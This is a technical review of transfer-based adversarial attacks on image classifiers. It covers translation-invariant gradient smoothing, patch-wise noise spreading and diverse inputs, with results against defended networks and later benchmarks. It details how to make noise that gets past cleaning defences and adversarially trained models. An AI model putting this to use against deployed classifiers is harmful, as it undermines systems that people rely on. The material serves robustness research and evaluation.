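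The paper's formula for the Gaussian kernel doesn't match its explanation. The formula is σ = k/√3, but the explanation is that the kernel's radius, k, equals 3σ, which requires σ = k/3. For a 15 by 15 kernel, where k = 7, σ is 4.0 pixels by the formula and 2.3 by the explanation. The entry at the end of the middle row has 22% of the central weight with the larger σ and 1.1% with the smaller. The formula therefore gives a flatter kernel, closer to the uniform one that transferred worst. Xiang and colleagues repeat the printed formula. Torchattacks follows the explanation in its code for a later patch-wise attack, where it spaces the kernel's entries evenly from −3 to 3 standard deviations.

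To choose the kernel's size, Dong and colleagues varied its width from 1 pixel, which leaves the gradient unchanged, to 21. The attack's success against five defences rose with the width and levelled off after 15, so they used 15 by 15 kernels against defended models.

For normally trained targets, the kernel was 7 by 7, on the reasoning that these networks rely on similar parts of an image and need less smoothing. The benefit depended on the target. Adding smoothing to M-DI²-FGSM raised success on VGG-16 and an older version of ResNet-152 by 8 to 12 points from every surrogate. Across the twelve pairings among the two Inception networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and the newer ResNet-152, smoothing raised success in some and lowered it in others, with an average change of zero.

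These sizes apply to smoothing the gradient and may not carry over to smoothing the finished noise. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) generates the noise with a neural network and then smooths it with a Gaussian filter. A kernel of width 3 worked best against adversarially trained models, and wider kernels weakened the attack.

### Results against eight defences

Dong and colleagues ran their main experiments on 1,000 images from the NIPS contest, with ε = 16, ten iterations and, for the attacks with diverse inputs, p = 0.7. They averaged the logits of four normally trained surrogates: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. The eight targets were the three ensemble adversarially trained networks, HGD, random resizing and padding, the third-placed contest entry, JPEG compression and total variance minimisation, which rebuilds the image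 with less variation between neighbouring pixels.

| Attack | IncRes-v2ens | HGD | Random resizing and padding | JPEG | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.4% | 4.9% | 13.8% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| TI-FGSM | 31.6% | 29.9% | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 32.8% | 38.6% | 32.8% | 67.7% | 45.6% |
| TI-MI-FGSM | 69.6% | 73.3% | 68.3% | 77.2% | 72.8% |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 45.9% | 57.7% | 51.7% | 82.5% | 61.9% |
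| TI-DIM | 78.0% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 82.0% |

Adding smoothing to diverse inputs with momentum raises the average success rate across the eight defences from 62% to 82%. The gain is largest on IncRes-v2ens, at 32 points, while success against JPEG compression rises by less than one point. Smoothing also narrows the range of success rates from 46–83% to 78–85%, so the defences that had looked much stronger than JPEG compression lose nearly all of their advantage.

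None of the surrogates was a defended model, so this test was harder than the contest, where attackers had copies of some of the networks the defences used. The surrogates and targets were still closely related. For example, IncRes-v2ens has the same architecture as one of the surrogates but was trained differently.

Attacks built on a single surrogate had lower success rates but similar gains from smoothing. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, smoothing raised the average success rate for diverse inputs with momentum from 20% to 41%, and with Inception-ResNet-v2 from 37% to 61%. Smoothing also worked when the budget limited the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean size of the change, instead of the change to each pixel. In that setting, the four-surrogate average rose from 50% to 62%, although success against JPEG compression fell slightly.

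Dong's group concluded, without querying the targets, that the defences were far from secure. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from queries, defeats some of the same defences directly.

### Adding rotation and scaling

Xiang and colleagues extended the method from small shifts to affine transformations, which they treat as combinations of shifts, rotations and changes of scale. An ordinary convolution can average over shifts but not rotations, because a rotation moves pixels near the edge further than pixels near the centre. In polar coordinates, which describe each pixel by its angle and distance from the centre, a rotation moves every pixel by the same angle, and a slight change of scale is roughly a shift in distance.

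The affine-invariant attack smooths the gradient twice. It convolves the gradient with the usual kernel, converts the result to polar coordinates, convolves it with a second kernel and converts it back. The attacker still computes only one gradient per step. AI-DIM, the version with momentum and diverse inputs, took 566 seconds to produce 1,000 adversarial examples, while expectation over transformation took 56,580 seconds with 50 samples in each of 50 steps.

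Xiang and colleagues tested transfer from Inception-ResNet-v2 to six defences with ε = 16. Two rely on training: ensemble adversarial training and adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits for an image and its adversarial version. The other four, which include JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, alter the input before an ordinary Inception-v3 classifies it.

| Target | M-DI²-FGSM | TI-DIM | AI-DIM |
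|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | 54.7% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 8.6% | 35.0% | 36.4% |
| JPEG compression | 71.3% | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 58.1% | 53.3% | 59.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 77.1% | 72.9% | 78.8% |
| RandMix (randomised input) | 50.0% | 43.2% | 50.0% |

AI-DIM matched or beat TI-DIM and the unsmoothed M-DI²-FGSM on every target. TI-DIM did better than M-DI²-FGSM against the two specially trained networks, especially the one trained with logit pairing, but worse against the other four. With three surrogates, TI-DIM averaged 67.6% and AI-DIM 72.9%.

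The extension also helped when Xiang and colleagues printed the 1,000 adversarial images and photographed the prints. With the camera rotated by about 15 degrees and the image at 0.8 of its size, Inception-v3 correctly classified 15.3% of the M-DI²-FGSM images, 7.6% of the TI-DIM images and 5.6% of the AI-DIM images. Inception-v3 was also the surrogate, so this test measures how well the noise survives printing, not how well it transfers.

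### Why smoothing helps

Dong and colleagues attribute the gain to attention. They used class activation mapping, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction, on three normally trained networks and four defences. The normally trained networks relied on similar regions, but the defences relied on different ones. They argue that ordinary adversarial noise depends on the regions that matter to the surrogate, and that averaging over shifts reduces this dependence. The maps show that the models differ, but a 15 by 15 kernel covers shifts of at most seven pixels, about 2% of the image's width, and it is hard to see how such small shifts could make up for the difference.

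A simpler explanation is that smooth noise survives the cleaning that many defences apply. *Guessing Smart* (2018) points out that most of the winning contest defences worked by denoising, median filtering or random transformation, all of which suppress noise that changes sharply from pixel to pixel. In the five-value row, averaging neighbouring pixels with the same (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) kernel shrinks the FGSM noise (16, −16, 16, −16, 16) to (4, 0, 0, 0, 4). The TI-FGSM noise (16, 16, −16, −16, −16) becomes (12, 8, −8, −16, −12) and keeps most of its strength.

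Good evidence for this comes from the successor to the NIPS contest, which was held before TI-FGSM appeared. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe in *CAAD 2018* how they won both of its attack tracks. For targeted attacks, they smoothed the gradient with a Gaussian filter to make the noise more general, but they made no argument about shifts. In their tests, they used ε = 32, ten iterations and a set of surrogates that included IncRes-v2ens. MI-FGSM made IncRes-v2ens predict the chosen label on 87.4% of images, but on only 0.05% when random resizing and padding were added in front of it. With smoothing, the rates were 82.4% and 45.3%, and success against HGD rose from 0% to 62.9%. Smoothing hardly changed the success rate on the network itself, so most of the gain must have come from getting past the cleaning step. Sharma and colleagues called the effect "not well-understood".

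But cleaning cannot be the whole explanation. TI-DIM gained more on IncRes-v2ens, which has no cleaning step when used alone, than on HGD. JPEG compression discards fine detail, yet smoothing had mixed results against an ordinary network defended by it in tests by Xiang and colleagues. With a single surrogate, smoothing raised the success rate of FGSM from 37.6% to 46.9% but lowered that of MI-FGSM from 60.3% to 56.9%.

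Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, offer an explanation for most of this. They used the discrete cosine transform to split adversarial noise into components ranging from broad waves (low frequency) to fine ones (high frequency), then ran MI-FGSM with the noise restricted to some of those components. Keeping the 128 by 128 lowest frequencies, 18.3% of the total, made the noise much more effective against IncRes-v2ens, both alone and with the cleaning steps of the top four contest defences placed in front of it. Keeping the same number of high, middle or random frequencies worked less well, so the benefit did not come only from having fewer components to search. A Gaussian filter on the noise gave the same pattern.

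The cleaning steps added almost no protection against low-frequency noise, and IncRes-v2ens was about as vulnerable to it as an undefended network. Adversarial training had apparently protected IncRes-v2ens mainly against high-frequency noise. Between normally trained networks, low-frequency noise transferred no better than ordinary noise.

This fits most of the TI-FGSM results. Smoothing helps greatly when the target contains an adversarially trained network and usually much less when it does not. Exceptions include the gains on VGG-16 and the older ResNet-152, both normally trained, and FGSM's gain against JPEG compression. Other work links smoothness to transfer without relying on shifted images. In *SmoothFool*, Dabouei (2020) computed smooth perturbations directly and found that they withstood defences and transferred between architectures better. PI-FGSM spreads excess noise to neighbouring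 pixels and likewise produces patches instead of fine grain.

The benefit of smooth noise may also depend on image size. Sharma and colleagues repeated their test against an adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Restricting the attack to the lowest 8 by 8 frequencies cut its white-box success from 54.6% to 37.0%.

Smooth noise is also easier to see. At ε = 16, Sharma and colleagues found the low-frequency changes perceptible, though not enough to alter what a person would say the image shows. An ℓ∞ budget doesn't distinguish smooth noise from fine noise, so a comparison at the same ε favours TI-FGSM if the attacker also needs to avoid notice. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) addresses this with a kernel that varies across the image. The kernel is close to uniform in rough areas, where texture hides the noise,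 and adapts in smooth areas such as skin, where the noise would stand out. The method is therefore not strictly translation-invariant, as the paper notes in a footnote.

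## PI-FGSM: spreading the excess noise to neighbouring pixels

TI-FGSM makes neighbouring pixels change together by averaging the gradient before each step. *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the patch-wise iterative attack, PI-FGSM, which gets a similar result by reusing excess noise. When a step would take a pixel past its budget, PI-FGSM uses the excess to push the surrounding pixels in the same direction before clipping it, whereas an ordinary attack only clips it.

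A "patch" here is a small cluster of pixels with similar noise. Every pixel stays within ε of its original value, unlike in attacks that cover part of a scene with a visible, unrestricted pattern such as a sticker. Some writers expand PI as "patch-based" or "pattern-based", but they mean the same method.

PI-FGSM is also the name of a different attack. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) used it for a "pre-gradient guided" version of MI-FGSM, which moves a little way along the previous gradient before computing the next one. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) use the name for this second attack in *BlackboxBench*, so their PI results don't measure the patch-wise attack. The two attacks are easy to mix up because their success rates from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 are similar, at 58.6% for the patch-wise attack and 60.2% for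 the other, but on IncRes-v2ens the rates are 28.8% and 6.5%. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, PI-FGSM means the patch-wise attack, even though Xiaosen Wang is first author of both that benchmark and the 2021 paper.

### One iteration

Single-step FGSM often transfers better than I-FGSM, so Gao and colleagues first tried a compromise, multiplying I-FGSM's usual step, ε/T, by an amplification factor β. With β above 1, many pixels reach the perturbation limit ε early, and clipping then discards part of every further step, which Gao and colleagues regard as a waste of gradient information.

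They had a second reason for spreading the excess noise. Like Dong's group, they observed that different networks rely on different regions of an image. Because these regions are usually clusters of pixels, they argued that clustered noise should cover more of the regions an unseen network relies on.

Each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the signs of the gradient at the current image and multiply them by β·ε/T. Add the result to a running total, a, which starts at zero.
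2. Find the excess C, the part of each entry of a that lies beyond ε.
3. Convolve C with a kernel W whose centre is zero and whose other entries are all 1/(k² − 1), where k is the kernel's width. Each pixel receives the average excess of its neighbours and none of its own.
4. Take the sign of this average and multiply it by a second factor, γ. Add the resulting push, P, to the running total.
5. Add both the gradient step and P to the image, then clip the image to the budget and to valid pixel values.

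In symbols:

a ← a + β · (ε/T) · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))

C = max(|a| − ε, 0) · sign(a)

P = γ · sign(W ∗ C),  a ← a + P

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + β · (ε/T) · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) + P}

The attack clips the image but not the running total a. It computes only one gradient per iteration, and the extra convolution adds little computation. While no entry of a exceeds ε, P is zero and the update is I-FGSM with a larger step.

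### Five pixels

This example uses a row of five pixels with ε = 16, ten iterations and β = 10, so each step is 16, the whole budget. It also sets γ to 16 and uses a kernel three pixels wide, which in one dimension is (1/2, 0, 1/2).

Suppose the first gradient has the signs (+, +, −, +, +). The noise becomes (16, 16, −16, 16, 16), and there is no excess yet. If the second gradient is positive everywhere, the second iteration runs like this:

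| Quantity | Value at the five pixels |
|---|---|
| Running total after the gradient step | (32, 32, 0, 32, 32) |
| Excess C | (16, 16, 0, 16, 16) |
| Average excess of the neighbours | (8, 8, 16, 8, 8) |
| Push P | (16, 16, 16, 16, 16) |
| Noise before clipping | (48, 48, 16, 48, 48) |
| Noise after clipping | (16, 16, 16, 16, 16) |

With the push, the middle pixel ends at +16, like its neighbours. Its two steps would otherwise cancel and leave it at 0.

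At these settings the noise is also hard to reverse. Suppose the third gradient is negative at all five pixels. The running total falls from (48, 48, 16, 48, 48) to (32, 32, 0, 32, 32), which still leaves an excess of 16 at four of them. The push is therefore +16 everywhere and cancels the gradient step, so the noise would stay at +16 however many negative gradients followed. With γ = 8, the third iteration would have reduced the noise to (8, 8, 0, 8, 8).

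This may explain why extra iterations add little. Gao and colleagues varied the number of iterations from 5 to 30 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, keeping each step equal to the whole budget. The average success rate on four normally trained targets was 55.2% after 5 iterations, 54.9% after 10 and 53.8% after 30. On Inc-v3ens3, the success rate rose from 33.6% to 40.2% between 5 and 10 iterations but reached only 41.1% after 30.

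### Choosing β, γ and the kernel

The larger step and the spreading both change the attack. Gao and colleagues varied only the spreading by keeping β at 10 and raising γ from 1, where the neighbours have little influence, to 16. They again used Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| γ | Inception-v4 | DenseNet-161 | Inc-v3ens3 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 36.5% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
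| 8 | 53.1% | 46.6% | 20.2% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 59.8% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 29.6% |

Plain I-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 29.6% of images and IncRes-v2ens on 5.5%. A larger step with hardly any spreading therefore accounts for about a third of the gain on Inception-v4 and almost none on IncRes-v2ens. Most of the benefit against the defended networks appears between γ = 8 and γ = 16, as the push grows to the size of the gradient step.

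Gao and colleagues found that setting γ to the size of the amplified step, β·ε/T, usually worked best. The main exception is when the attack also uses diverse inputs against normally trained targets. In that case they set β = 2.5, which makes each step 4, and γ = 2. Raising γ from 3 to 16 cut the success rate on Inception-v4 from 73.2% to 51.9%. Diverse inputs also work poorly with a very large β, perhaps because each step then depends too much on one random transformation.

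The best kernel width depends on both the surrogate and the target:

| Surrogate | Target | Best width |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | Normally trained | 3 |
| Normally trained | Ensemble adversarially trained | 7 |
| Normally trained | Feature-denoising | 21 |
| Feature-denoising | Feature-denoising | 3 |

The feature-denoising networks are adversarially trained models, most with added layers that clean up the network's internal signals. Against them, a kernel of width 21 was only slightly better than smaller ones. TI-FGSM follows the same pattern, with narrow kernels for normally trained targets and wide ones for defended targets. The kernel's shape matters less here than its width. A Gaussian kernel changed the results by only about one percentage point, so Gao and colleagues kept the uniform one, which has no extra parameter to set.

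Torchattacks fixes the width at 3 in its version of PI-FGSM, so a user who tests a defended model with it gets a weaker attack than the published one unless they edit the code. The function also accepts a momentum value and a probability of diverse inputs, but the code never uses either.

### Normally trained targets

The main experiments used the 1,000 images from the NIPS contest, ε = 16 and ten iterations. From Inception-v3, the success rates on four other normally trained networks were:

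| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 33.1% | 33.9% | 41.4% |
| I-FGSM | 29.6% | 19.4% | 20.3% | 20.7% |
| DI-FGSM | 54.2% | 32.1% | 43.6% | 30.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 54.1% | 43.5% | 50.9% | 45.8% |
| PI-FGSM | 58.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 61.7% |

PI-FGSM leads on all four target models, but by a wide margin only on DenseNet-161. With the other three surrogates, too, its lead was wide only on that target. Across all four surrogates, it beat the best earlier attack in the table by 12.7 to 17.2 points on DenseNet-161. In the other twelve pairings of surrogate and target, its average lead was 0.2 points, and it lost in five.

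The likely reason is image size. DenseNet-161 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so Gao and colleagues had to shrink the finished adversarial images from 299 by 299. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, and patches of similar noise survive this better than fine noise does. Gao and colleagues give the same explanation, and it fits the data better than the idea that patches cover more of the regions an unseen network relies on, because that should have helped against all the targets. A three-wide kernel can spread excess noise by only one pixel per iteration, or nine pixels over the whole attack, which is about 3% of the image's width.

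The advantage could still be useful to a real attacker, because many systems resize an image before classifying it. However, it comes from how well the noise withstands resizing, so it is weak evidence of how similar two networks are.

Combining the methods gives higher success rates than using any one alone. M-DI²-FGSM averaged 75.9% over the sixteen pairings, and adding patch-wise noise raised this to 78.7%. Repeated runs of PI-FGSM differ by a similar amount. Its success rate when transferring from Inception-v3 to DenseNet-161 is 61.7% in the main results and 60.2% in the appendix, apparently with the same settings.

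### Ensemble adversarially trained targets

Patch-wise noise helps more against the three ensemble adversarially trained networks. These are averages over the three targets and four single surrogates, with a 7 by 7 kernel and β = 10 for the patch-wise attacks:

| Attack | Gradient steps | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 10 | 10.7% |
| DI-FGSM | 10 | 15.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 22% |
| TI-FGSM | 1 | 31.1% |
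| PI-FGSM | 10 | 40.1% |
| TPI-FGSM (with smoothing) | 10 | 49.8% |
| TI-DIM | 10 | 54.6% |
| DTPI-FGSM (with smoothing and diverse inputs) | 10 | 56.6% |

PI-FGSM beats TI-FGSM by 9 points, but it takes ten steps in this comparison and TI-FGSM takes only one. Results from Dong's group, who used the same four surrogates together, allow a fairer comparison. Their version of TI-FGSM with ten steps and momentum fooled IncRes-v2ens on 69.6% of images, compared with 51.3% for PI-FGSM in the equivalent test by Gao and colleagues.

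The two experiments are similar enough to compare. Both used the contest images and ε = 16, and their success rates on IncRes-v2ens for FGSM, MI-FGSM and one-step TI-FGSM differ by only 0.1 points. So PI-FGSM is not stronger than TI-FGSM against this model when TI-FGSM can take ten steps with momentum. Gao and colleagues left momentum out of their attack on defended models because it can reduce the success rate against those models.

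The two kinds of smoothing complement each other. TPI-FGSM smooths the gradient before taking its sign, then spreads whatever exceeds the budget. With four surrogates, this raised success on IncRes-v2ens from 51.3% to 74.0%. Adding diverse inputs, which gives DTPI-FGSM, raised it to 83.4%, compared with 76.6% for TI-DIM. With a single surrogate, DTPI-FGSM beat TI-DIM by only 2 points on average, and TI-DIM did better in some pairings.

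### Feature-denoising targets

All these attacks largely fail against the feature-denoising networks. Gao and colleagues tested three robust networks, two with denoising layers and an adversarially trained baseline without them. They did not count images that each network misclassifies without an attack. The surrogates were the same four normally trained networks, attacked together, with β = 5 and γ = 8 for the patch-wise methods.

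| Attack | Inc-v3ens3 | ResNeXt-101 with denoising | ResNet-152 with denoising | ResNet-152 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 26.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 51.9% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| TI-FGSM (one step) | 39.3% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| PI-FGSM | 61.0% | 8.7% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| TI-DIM | 81.2% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| DTPI-FGSM | 89.3% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

DTPI-FGSM fools Inc-v3ens3 on almost nine images in ten, but none of the tested attacks succeeds on even 12% of images against any of the three robust networks. The baseline resists about as well as the two networks with denoising layers, so adversarial training must provide most of the protection against transfer. A defence that both DTPI-FGSM and TI-DIM can defeat is therefore a poor substitute for an adversarially trained model. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues also shows little difference between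 attacks on an adversarially trained network, with success rates of 42.1% for PI-FGSM and 39.7% for I-FGSM.

Changing the surrogate matters much more than changing the attack. Gao and colleagues next used each of the three robust networks in turn as the surrogate and the other two as targets, with β = 2.5, γ = 1 and a kernel of width 3.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on the other two networks |
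|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 57–58% | 33–35% |
| TI-FGSM (one step) | 65–70% | 44–49% |
| FGSM | 67–71% | 45–49% |
| TI-DIM | 70–74% | 49–54% |
| MI-FGSM | 79–82% | 54–57% |
| I-FGSM | 82–84% | 55–58% |
| PI-FGSM | 87–88% | 61–63% |

Even plain I-FGSM now does about five times as well as the best combination built on normally trained surrogates. The surrogates and targets are similar, since all three are adversarially trained and two share an architecture, so an attacker without such a similar surrogate should expect worse results. Still, the figures show that these networks are not immune to transferred noise.

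The usual order of the attacks is also reversed when the surrogate is robust. Diverse inputs, momentum and gradient smoothing all lower transfer, and the attacks that fool the surrogate most often also fool the targets most often. I-FGSM fools a normally trained surrogate nearly every time, so the later methods only have to improve transfer. A robust surrogate is harder to fool. DI-FGSM fails against it on more than four images in ten, which leaves fewer successful adversarial images to transfer. *The Scissors Effect* later found the same reversal for diverse inputs.

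PI-FGSM's lead in this test probably comes more from its larger steps than from its patches. It used a push of only 1, compared with a gradient step of 4. Gao and colleagues found that success barely changed for pushes between 1 and 3, and fell for pushes above 4. I-FGSM took ten steps of 1.6, so a pixel could use the full budget only if its gradient never changed sign. With a robust surrogate, it is worth trying larger steps with I-FGSM before concluding that patch-wise noise is the better method.

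### PI-FGSM++ for targeted attacks

The experiments so far counted any wrong label as a success. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds a single operation to PI-FGSM for attacks that must produce one chosen label. The attacker averages the logits of several surrogates as usual, then divides them by a temperature τ before converting them to probabilities. With τ = 1, PI-FGSM++ is the targeted version of PI-FGSM. The paper uses τ = 1.5.

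Gao and colleagues give an example with five surrogates and two classes. The surrogates' logits for the target label are 20, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which average 5, and all five give the true label a logit of 3. The averaged model gives the target label a probability of 0.88, although four of the five surrogates give the true label a higher logit. With τ = 10, the probability drops to 0.55, so the loss is larger. They argue that this makes the attack keep changing the image until more of the surrogates classify it as the target.

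A larger loss cannot fully explain why the temperature τ helps, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient. With two classes, dividing the logits by τ rescales the gradient without changing any signs. The temperature can change signs with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because it shifts weight from the highest-scoring non-target classes to lower-scoring ones. The attack then moves the image away from many classes at once, which may be why the image transfers better.

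Gao and colleagues tested this with ε = 16, 20 iterations and a kernel of width 3. For normally trained targets, they attacked five networks together and held out a sixth as the target. For ensemble adversarially trained targets, they used six normally trained networks and two of the three defended networks as surrogates. "DTMPo" in the table is TI-DIM with a loss designed for targeted attacks.

| Attack | Held-out normally trained network | Held-out defended network |
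|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 23.2% | – |
| TI-DIM | – | 13.9% |
| DTMPo-FGSM | 36.7% | 20.3% |
| PI-FGSM | 41.4% | – |
| PI-FGSM++ | 45.9% | – |
| DTPI-FGSM | – | 50.4% |
| DTPI-FGSM++ | 68.1% | 53.4% |

The temperature added 3 to 4.5 points, much less than the patch-wise method. It appears to help only with amplified steps, since it made almost no difference at β = 1 but added about 5 points at β = 3. The benefit of wider kernels did not carry over to targeted attacks. On ResNet-50, widening the kernel from 3 to 5 lowered the success rate of targeted PI-FGSM by about 20 points.

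These results are also partly due to surrogates that resemble the target. Three of the six normally trained networks are ResNets of different depths. PI-FGSM++ averaged 58% when the target was one of these ResNets and the other two were among the surrogates, and 34% when the target was one of the other three networks. In the defended test, the attacker always had two surrogates trained in much the same way as the target.

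The earlier attacks may also have had too few iterations. In the test against defended models, TI-DIM produced the target label on only 46.3% of images even on the combined surrogates it was optimised against, compared with 93.6% for DTPI-FGSM. Without amplification, each of its 20 steps had a size of only 0.8. Byun's group gave targeted attacks 300 iterations, so the patch-wise attacks' large lead at 20 iterations may mainly reflect how quickly they use up the perturbation budget.

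## How the three methods fare in later tests, and why they transfer

The papers that introduced DI-FGSM, TI-FGSM and PI-FGSM each used their own settings and comparison attacks, and tested only convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. Later researchers ran many transfer attacks under common settings and also targeted vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare every patch with the others. DI-FGSM did best of the three in these tests. TI-FGSM and PI-FGSM still work well against certain defences but add little against transformers.

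### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and sorted them into six categories by what each one changes:

- **Gradient-based** attacks change how gradients become steps. MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM belong here.
- **Input transformation** attacks compute the gradient on altered copies of the image, as DI-FGSM does. TI-FGSM also belongs here because its smoothing stands in for small shifts.
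- **Advanced objective functions** replace the usual loss, often with one that disrupts the network's internal features.
- **Model-related** attacks alter the surrogate or the way gradients pass back through it.
- **Ensemble-based** attacks use several surrogates.
- **Generation-based** attacks train a separate network to produce the noise.

Most of the tests used 1,000 images, ε = 16, ten steps of size 1.6 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The other models were three convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The defences were an adversarially trained network, HGD, randomised smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote) and two systems that clean the image before it is classified, NRP and DiffPure. NRP is a network trained to remove adversarial noise. DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type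 of image generator.

Averaging the results within each group gives:

| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| TI with momentum | 47.9% | 18.5% | 37.7% |
| DI with momentum | 64.8% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| PI (no momentum) | 64.0% | 19.8% | 42.2% |

Diverse inputs improve on MI-FGSM in all three groups, and the gain is especially large on transformers. PI-FGSM nearly matches DI on convolutional networks and beats it on the defences, although it doesn't use momentum. Its lead on the defences comes mostly from DiffPure, which it fools on 38.3% of images, compared with 19.9% for DI. On transformers, PI-FGSM does better than I-FGSM but worse than MI-FGSM.

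The defence averages make every attack look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, apparently including images the model would have misclassified without an attack. All five attacks score about 40% on the adversarially trained network, so much of that score is probably ordinary error. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the error rate without an attack for a similar network. That network misclassified 22.2% of unaltered images and 22.9% of adversarial images made with diverse inputs, so the attack added less than one percentage point.

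### Newer transformations

Several later attacks transfer much better than DI. The averages below cover all 13 models, including the surrogate. Every attack except PI uses momentum.

| Attack | What it changes | Average | ViT | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI | Smooths the gradient | 38.8% | 15.3% | 32.3% |
| PI | Spreads excess noise | 44.7% | 16.3% | 38.3% |
| SIM | Scales down the pixel values by several factors | 47.9% | 24.5% | 17.7% |
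| DI | Resizes and pads the image | 49.6% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Admix | Blends in a little of an image from another class | 56.6% | 32.5% | 20.7% |
| SIA | Transforms each block of the image differently | 71.1% | 50.0% | 27.8% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 74.0% | 54.3% | 32.4% |
| DeCoWA | Warps the image elastically | 74.4% | 59.8% | 41.3% |
| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine | 76.4% | 63.2% | 42.1% |
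| OPS | Combines transformations with random perturbations | 91.2% | 90.6% | 88.9% |

OPS improves on DI by far the most. SIA, BSR and DeCoWA, which transform parts of the image differently, beat DI by more than 20 points. Zheng and colleagues explain that SIA transforms each block separately because this gives much more variety than a single transformation of the whole image, while still preserving the overall layout.

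But the newer attacks also tend to average the gradients of several transformed copies at each step, while DI normally uses one. The multi-size version of DI reaches 68.1% by averaging alone, which is close to SIA's result. Wang and colleagues note the extra computation and recommend that authors report it.

Newer attacks do not always outperform older ones. Three later transformation attacks, MaskBlock, ATTA and LPM, averaged between 39.7% and 41.8%, well below DI. PI-FGSM, which needs only one gradient per step, beats SIA and BSR against DiffPure. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes input transformations as often insufficient and recommends combining them with gradient-based attacks. This assessment fits most of the table, but the result for OPS is hard to reconcile with it.

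### What fairer comparisons changed

Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks and compared similar ones using the same number of transformed copies, which reversed some published rankings. For example, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning (VT), which averages gradients at randomly perturbed versions of the image, fooled ResNet-50 on 68.6% of images using 20 copies. DI reached 65.4% with one copy, which made VT seem better, but 76.5% with 20 copies.

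When both methods used five copies and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images and Admix on 86.7%. Admix probably beats DI in the 2026 benchmark because it averages over more copies there.

The number of iterations also affects the comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with momentum transfer best within ten iterations and can then get worse. Attacks with input transformations take longer to converge, so the researchers ran them for 50. The usual ten-iteration test therefore favours attacks with momentum and underrates DI without it.

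Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, questioned the baselines. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, used each of ten networks in turn as the surrogate and the other nine as targets, with ε = 8 and 100 iterations. They reported accuracy after each attack. Every model classified the original images correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus that accuracy.

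VT and two other attacks, IR and TAIG, came with more elaborate explanations for their success. Li and colleagues compared each with a simple attack that applied the same kind of random change to the input and averaged the same number of gradients. The simple attacks transferred better, which suggests that VT, IR and TAIG transfer mainly because they average gradients.

They also searched for the best combination of known techniques. I-FGSM alone averaged 8.4%. Adding random noise, patch dropping on the perturbation, diverse inputs, shifted inputs and momentum with a look-ahead step raised this to 57.6%, the best result. Adding Admix as well lowered it to 55.9%, possibly because the altered images no longer resembled any of the surrogate's training images. The choice among three kinds of momentum changed the result by less than 0.1 points.

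A method that improves a weak baseline can fail to improve a strong one. NAA, an attack on the network's internal features, raised the average success rate from 8.4% to 27.4% when added to I-FGSM, but lowered it slightly, from 57.6% to 57.4%, when added to the best combination.

Neither TA-Bench nor the tests by Zhao and colleagues covered the patch-wise attack. The "PI" in both is a different method with the same name, a look-ahead form of momentum.

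Two other corrections make the tests more realistic. Many earlier experiments fed adversarial images straight into the target, although deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image first. When Li and colleagues added these steps, I-FGSM's average success rate with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. Suya and colleagues object to comparing attacks by iteration count because a real attacker has limited time. Given equal time, some attacks can run more iterations and succeed more often.

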